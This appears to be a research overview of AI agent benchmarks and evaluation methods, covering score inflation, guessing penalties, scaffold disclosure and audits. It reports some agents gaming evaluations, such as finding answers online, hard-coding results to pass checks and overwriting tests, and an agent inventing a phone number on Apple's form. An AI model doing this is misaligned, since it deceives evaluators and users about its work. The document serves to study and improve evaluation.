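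GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks. In the same scaffold, it fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. It scored 23.3% on the exam's 105 Linux tasks that command-line agents can attempt, so having to use a mouse and screen doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. The answer format doesn't explain it either, since both tests require finished work and use programs for most of the grading.

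A lack of professional knowledge probably explains some failures on open-ended work. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote improvised scripts when a professional would have used specialised software.

GPT-5.5 in Codex completed none of the 38 tasks in the benchmark's hardest tier. This 0% is less informative than it seems, because the tier consists of tasks that most agents fail.

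Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists full completion rates of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra in *Agents' Last Exam*. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* quotes a much higher figure, 75.8%, from a Google DeepMind model card, but this is an average score that includes partial credit. Opus 5.5's average score was 63.2% on an earlier version of the test.

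In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and web apps, with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5, with a better scaffold, later reached 15.8%.

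Three models have results on both tests.

| Model | Agents' Last Exam, fully completed | Remote Labor Index, as good as a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.5 comes first on Agents' Last Exam but last on the Remote Labor Index. Its 2-point lead over Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam could easily be chance, since the test has only about 150 tasks. Fable 5's 9.5-point lead on the Remote Labor Index is too large to be chance, since the standard error with about 250 projects is just under 3 points. The tests also differ in their scaffolds and mix of fields, so human grading may not be why the rankings differ. Still, the automatically graded result would have been a poor guide for a freelance client choosing between the models.

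### When guessing pays in medicine

The medical exam questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study come with the relevant facts already selected, even without answer options. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and can put off a diagnosis until the results arrive.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that a model can raise its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, a habit that harms real clinical decisions. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $c$. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing is better than holding back only when

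$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a guess can raise the model's score but can't lower it. In a clinic, if a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should give a diagnosis only when it is more than 80% sure. A model that is 40% sure should therefore answer on the exam but order another test in the clinic.

An ordinary exam score does not measure whether the model would do this. A sequential test would measure it if the test started with only the patient's complaint, made the model request every further fact, and penalized each request and each wrong diagnosis.

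### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations for testing agents on work that is too long or messy for a benchmark. The agent gets one task, or a few, that would take a person days or weeks. It usually works with live services and real users. People may help it past some obstacles, and the evaluators judge the run mainly by reading the agent's logs. Not every feature is required, so Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, although it ran in a closed environment.

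The group started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first experiment, it asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in the agent program OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy. The evaluators wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process.

The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. Building and submitting the app cost $25, but checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent, without being told to, changed how it checked, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

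People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form when it could have asked for one, and the evaluators found this only by reading the logs. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so a real-world standard can be looser than a benchmark's.

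If a website's robot check stops an agent, a benchmark counts a failure even though the agent may be able to do the job. Human help can prevent such failures, but it can also make an agent look more independent than it is. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want people to help only with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and to record when, why and how they helped. They acknowledge that this takes judgement, for instance in deciding whether a crash was the agent's fault.

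They also advise evaluators to state beforehand which ability a success would demonstrate, do practice runs, monitor the agent as it works, report the cost, and publish the logs so that others can check the conclusions. The C compiler shows why evaluators should state the ability beforehand. It cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce.

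### Research without a fixed target

Agents do well at research when a program can score each attempt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated search found a method for further training a language model, which scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. The search could test an idea and adjust based on the score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on work without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 for its running costs and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would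 a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to broken servers and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the data-detection project, the agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The paper's reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

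The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

A weak scaffold could have caused this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent used real data, which was an improvement, but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. A fault in OpenClaw therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results, though a scaffold designed for research might still do better.

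The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent with no good result couldn't say so and stop. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But AI reviewers made similar criticisms, which makes it less likely that the human reviewers' verdicts were only prejudice.

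Blind peer review avoids some of these problems but is unreliable in other ways. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

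### What one or two runs can show

The small number of runs is a more basic weakness. If each of an agent's papers had a 50% chance of acceptance, two in a row would be rejected a quarter of the time. By the usual 5% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, because $(1 - 0.78)^2 \approx 0.05$. The single App Store success would also not be very surprising for an agent that succeeds one time in ten.

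The results are more informative than these figures suggest because the evaluators know why each run ended as it did. The same faults appeared in both projects and again with another model and scaffold, so they are more likely to recur than a single unlucky mistake would be. The results still aren't enough to rank models, and Kapoor and colleagues say that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents.

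Success can be informative even when it is rare. If an agent can publish an app once for $1,000, Apple has reason to prepare for many such submissions. The group told Apple about its result four weeks before publishing it. But a business deciding whether to give the agent fifty apps to publish needs to know the success rate, which one run can't provide.

### What else differs between the tests

Most of these comparisons change several things besides how open the task is.

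| Comparison | Same models? | Same tasks? | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME and the USA olympiad | Mostly | No | Proofs, harder problems, expert marking |
| SWE-bench tests and maintainers | Yes | Yes | Grading standard |
| Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam | Yes | No | Length, professional knowledge |
| Agents' Last Exam and Remote Labor Index | Yes | No | Human grading, fields, scaffolds |
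| Research with and without a fixed score | No | No | Clear goal, grading, models, time |

Only METR's review of SWE-bench patches isolates one cause. The maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests, so the 24-point gap comes from the grading standard, apart from errors in the adjustment, and not from guessing or answer options.

The effect of answer format is clearest in the earlier studies that removed the answer options from the same questions. Answer format can't explain the low scores on Agents' Last Exam, because the agent had no options in either test.

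Longer tasks can lower a score even if the model is just as reliable at each step. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a project's 20 requirements, it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 64.7% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam but fully completed only 38.1% of the tasks. A client who can fix small faults may care more about the average score than the full-completion rate.

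Unclear goals are a plausible cause of the research failures. The App Store agent, an older model in the same scaffold, was finished when Apple approved the app, whereas the research agents had to judge whether their own results were good enough. However, the research questions were also much harder, and no one has yet tested the same task with both a clear and an unclear goal.

Comparisons across sources tend to overstate the gap between closed-test scores and open-ended results because the models tested differ in age. Human evaluations take longer to organise than automated tests, so the open-ended results usually come from older models. For example, comparing Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench with the maintainers' verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would show a large gap, but part of it would be due to progress between the two models.

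### A paired study

A better study would turn each of a few hundred finished professional projects into five tests. The same models would take every test several times, using the same scaffold.

| Version of the project | What the step from the previous version measures |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question about a key decision | – |
| The same question without options | Answer format |
| The whole project, with exact instructions and automatic grading | Length and execution |
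| The same finished work, graded by professionals who don't know who made it | Grading standard |
| The whole project from the client's original brief, graded the same way | Unclear goals |

Professionals would also do some of the projects under the same conditions, because METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches written by people. Some runs would allow a round of feedback, to measure how many faults an agent can correct when someone points them out.

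To show whether closed-test scores predict open-ended work, the study would need many models as well as many projects. If the two kinds of score correlated at 0.8 across ten models, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 models, it would be about 0.62 to 0.90. The models should include several released within a few months of each other, so that general progress over time doesn't produce the correlation by itself.

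If the closed scores ranked models of the same age in nearly the same order as the professionals did, developers could use cheap tests to compare models and reserve expensive reviews for estimating how much work a model can do. Otherwise, a buyer choosing between two leading models would have to try both on the work itself. A cheaper first step would be to use METR's design and have maintainers review patches by the newest models. This could be done now, and would show whether the 24-point gap has closed.

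## How to test for inflated scores and report results fairly

People who disagree about whether scores are too high or too low can use the same checks to find out. The table lists these checks roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | Tasks that count as solved by default | Shortcuts that require some action |
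| Show the options without the question | Clues in the options | Clues that appear only when question and options are read together |
| Submit a list of common answers | Answers that are easy to guess | Informed hunches about a particular question |
| Remove the options | Help from recognising or ruling out options | Right answers reached by wrong reasoning |
| Rerun with nothing changed | Differences due to chance | Faults that affect every run |
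| Use a second scaffold | Results that depend on one scaffold | Faults that both scaffolds share |
| Use fresh or hidden tasks | Memorised answers and tuning to old tasks | Tuning to that type of task |
| Read the logs | Cheating, crashes and confusing instructions | Anything the logs leave out, such as private reasoning |

Some results that look like score inflation have other causes. A model may beat chance when shown only the answer options because it knows the subject, as with the Ukrainian law exam. Scores may fall when the options are removed because some questions make no sense without them, so evaluators should screen the questions before using answer matching. Scores may also drop on fresh tasks because the new tasks are harder. To check this, evaluators can also run an older model whose training ended before either set of tasks came out.

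### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that does nothing should score zero, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the do-nothing agent passed, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes if the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that never replies therefore gets the same score on these tasks as one that understands the rules and refuses.

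Impossible requests are still useful in a benchmark, because a real agent should refuse them. But averaging them with the other requests makes the score hard to interpret. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could consist mostly of refusals or mostly of completed bookings. If the two kinds of request were scored separately, the do-nothing agent would get about 0% on the possible ones and 100% on the impossible ones. The researchers have since released a patch, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*.

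Evaluators can extend this check by giving the grader deliberately bad work. In the data-collection test from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, an empty data file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648 out of 1.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a 43-item checklist in three parts. The first covers task validity, which means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which means the grader passes the work if and only if the agent solved the task. The third covers reporting, and includes publishing the results of what UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* calls "trivial agents (e.g., one that does nothing)".

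Of the ten widely used benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only GAIA had a published result for something close to a trivial agent (a search engine).

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests, even though they are in a password-protected archive | An agent can get 100% without solving anything |
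| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld result shows why people who worry that benchmarks underrate models should also want these checks. WebArena also relies partly on a model as a judge, and *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by one of the checklist's authors, reports that this judge made mistakes on sums as simple as 45 + 8.

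The checklist works better as a list of things to test than as a grade, because each item counts equally within its part, however serious the flaw is. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project's web page, lists τ-bench fourth of the ten benchmarks with 65.4 out of 100 and SWE-Lancer sixth with 61.3. Yet an agent could get full marks on SWE-Lancer by replacing the tests.

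Some newer benchmarks report how they meet the checklist. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent scores their work on a hidden test set, and another checks the logs for cheating. The paper also reports the variation between runs and compares the agents with a simple search over training settings. It acknowledges that it has no comparison with human researchers.

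### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Applying such checks to many agents takes a lot of engineering. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) built shared software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000.

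The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks a frontier of the models with the best accuracy for a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token, was on it for seven of the nine. A very cheap model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, so the frontier is more useful for choosing a model to buy than for ranking models by ability.

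Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. With the same models, they did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the benchmark-specific scaffold and 34% with the general-purpose one, according to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. This 17-task difference is too large to attribute to chance. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

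Two of the leaderboard's findings need careful interpretation. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold, but the two agents also used different models. The researchers also found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out that way by chance, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy.

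Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the logs for shortcuts and failures. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases where an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two other tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the checks. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes charged the wrong credit card, which lowers the score no more than leaving the task undone.

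Logs can also reveal faults in the evaluation itself. One τ-bench scaffold had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the scaffold from their analysis. On three other benchmarks, agents encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. They might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but the figure is high enough that evaluators should read the logs before blaming a low score on the model.

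The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This shows how often the search raised a false alarm, but not how many shortcuts it missed. A better test would also have people read some unflagged logs.

The leaderboard has since grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Hardy and colleagues used this larger dataset to work out where extra testing helps most. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, they project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

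### Making a blind guess worth nothing

Evaluators can discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$. A blind guess among $k$ options then earns on average

$$\frac{1}{k} - c\cdot\frac{k-1}{k},$$

which is zero when $c = 1/(k-1)$. This is the exam penalty described earlier, and guessing still pays for a model that can rule out some of the options.

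Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. As with the medical exams discussed earlier, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so guessing is a better strategy than answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, graded this way.

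Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 short-answer questions correctly and 10 incorrectly. On the other 30, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets five right. Ordinary grading puts the second model ahead by 65 to 60. With a penalty of one mark per wrong answer, the first leads by 50 to 30.

The incentive follows from the arithmetic. It is less certain whether the incentive explains much of the false information that models give users, because that depends on how closely developers train for these scores.

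Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. For a threshold $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is the earlier rule for when a diagnosis is worth guessing, solved for the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Setting $t = 1/k$ gives the penalty for blind guessing, so under the old exam rule, answering is worthwhile only with more confidence than a blind guesser has.

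### Penalties also measure willingness to answer

A penalised score can reflect a model's caution far more than its knowledge, so two models with the same knowledge can get very different scores. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right would average −9.1 points per question, worse than a program that always replies "I don't know".

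Training can change this caution. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder MATH problems, using different penalties for wrong answers. The last two columns show the same results graded in two ways.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | −25.4 |
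| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 35.4 |

Each copy gets the top score under the rule it was trained for. Instructions can have a similar effect without a change in training. Agents on AssistantBench are instructed not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even when it had found the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

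The simplest solution is to publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, so that readers can apply whatever penalty for wrong answers suits their purpose. A hospital might choose a high penalty. A safety evaluator testing whether a model could help with a weapon should use no penalty and press the model to answer, because missing answers could hide its capabilities.

### Disclosing the scaffold

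In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. The card has seven parts:

- the computing environment, including time limits and internet access
- the tools and how they report errors
- what the model sees and remembers
- the rules for retrying and stopping
- what the logs record
- how the scaffold checks the model's work
- what the agent has permission to do

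They supported the proposal with an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. But they had chosen models with nearly equal coding scores and designed the scaffolds to differ, so the scaffold was likely to matter more. They don't claim the ratio holds elsewhere, and Liu and Han found much smaller differences between finished coding products. A different model came first in each scaffold, but the leads were 0.5 to 2.5 points, which could be chance with 100 tasks.

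Zhang and colleagues accept that agreeing on a standard scaffold is one valid method, but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold. Separating the model from the scaffold is artificial for customers, who buy the two together, but it is necessary for claiming that one model is better than another. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two scaffolds, and their own larger experiment cost only $216.

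The card leaves out some things that readers need, such as how long people spent tuning the scaffold. A full report would include them, and a company could disclose them all without revealing its prompts.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score is an average or the best result |
| Selection rule | Who or what chose the final answer, and whether the choice used the answer key |
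| Tools | Everything the model could use, including internet access and memory |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps and tokens, and the actual cost per task |
| Tuning effort | How long people worked on the set-up, and on which tasks |
| Grader | Whether a program, a model or a person graded the work, and how often the grader was wrong in a check |

### Auditing a headline score

Suppose a company announces that its new model completes 84% of the 200 tasks in an office-work benchmark, while its closest rival completes 66%. An auditor gets access to both models, the scaffold and the logs. The tasks have no answer options and require finished documents, so the auditor skips the checks designed for closed-answer tests.

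| Step | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 84% | 66% |
| New model picks from its own four attempts | 75% | – |
| Average of four single attempts | 70% | 66% |
| Without tasks that a do-nothing agent passes | 70% | 66% |
| After fixing faults found in the logs | 69% | 66% |
| Both models in a plain scaffold with the same tools | 63% | 64% |
| Both models on 200 new, hidden tasks in the company's scaffold | 61% | 62% |

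The new model's 84% score counts a task as complete if any of four attempts passed the official grader, whereas the rival had one attempt per task. Customers don't have the official grader to identify a successful attempt. If the new model has to choose among its own attempts, it scores 75%, which a customer could reproduce for $12 per task. A single attempt costs $3 and succeeds 70% of the time.

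An agent that does nothing passes 16 of the 200 tasks. On average, the new model passes 12 of these 16 and 128 of the other 184, so excluding the 16 hardly changes its score (70% to 69.6%).

The logs showed that the new model had found the published answers to eight tasks online and had failed five others because the test's mail server crashed. With the answers blocked and the server repaired, the model completed three of the eight tasks and four of the five. The two faults had almost cancelled out, so its total only fell from 128 to 127.

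**Reruns.** The new model now leads by 3 points, which could easily be luck. If the two models have different results on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of the lead is about 2 to 4 points, depending on how much of that disagreement is due to chance.

When both models are tested in a second, plain scaffold, the new model's score drops 6 points and the rival's drops 2. The company's scaffold therefore seems to help its own model more, and the new model's small lead disappears in the plain one.

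The company spent six weeks improving the scaffold on the same 200 tasks. On the new tasks, the rival's score drops 4 points, perhaps because these tasks are harder or because the scaffold was fitted to the old ones. The new model's score drops 8 points. The extra 4-point drop could mean that the new model had trained on the old tasks, but it could also be chance.

**Grader.** A program checks the documents. The auditor has an office manager review 50 that passed, and the manager rejects five. About 10% of the passes may therefore be unusable, which would reduce the 61% on new tasks to about 55%.

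The company could fairly announce that its model passes the automatic checks on 61% of new office tasks in one attempt, at $3 per task, and that it performs about as well as its closest rival.
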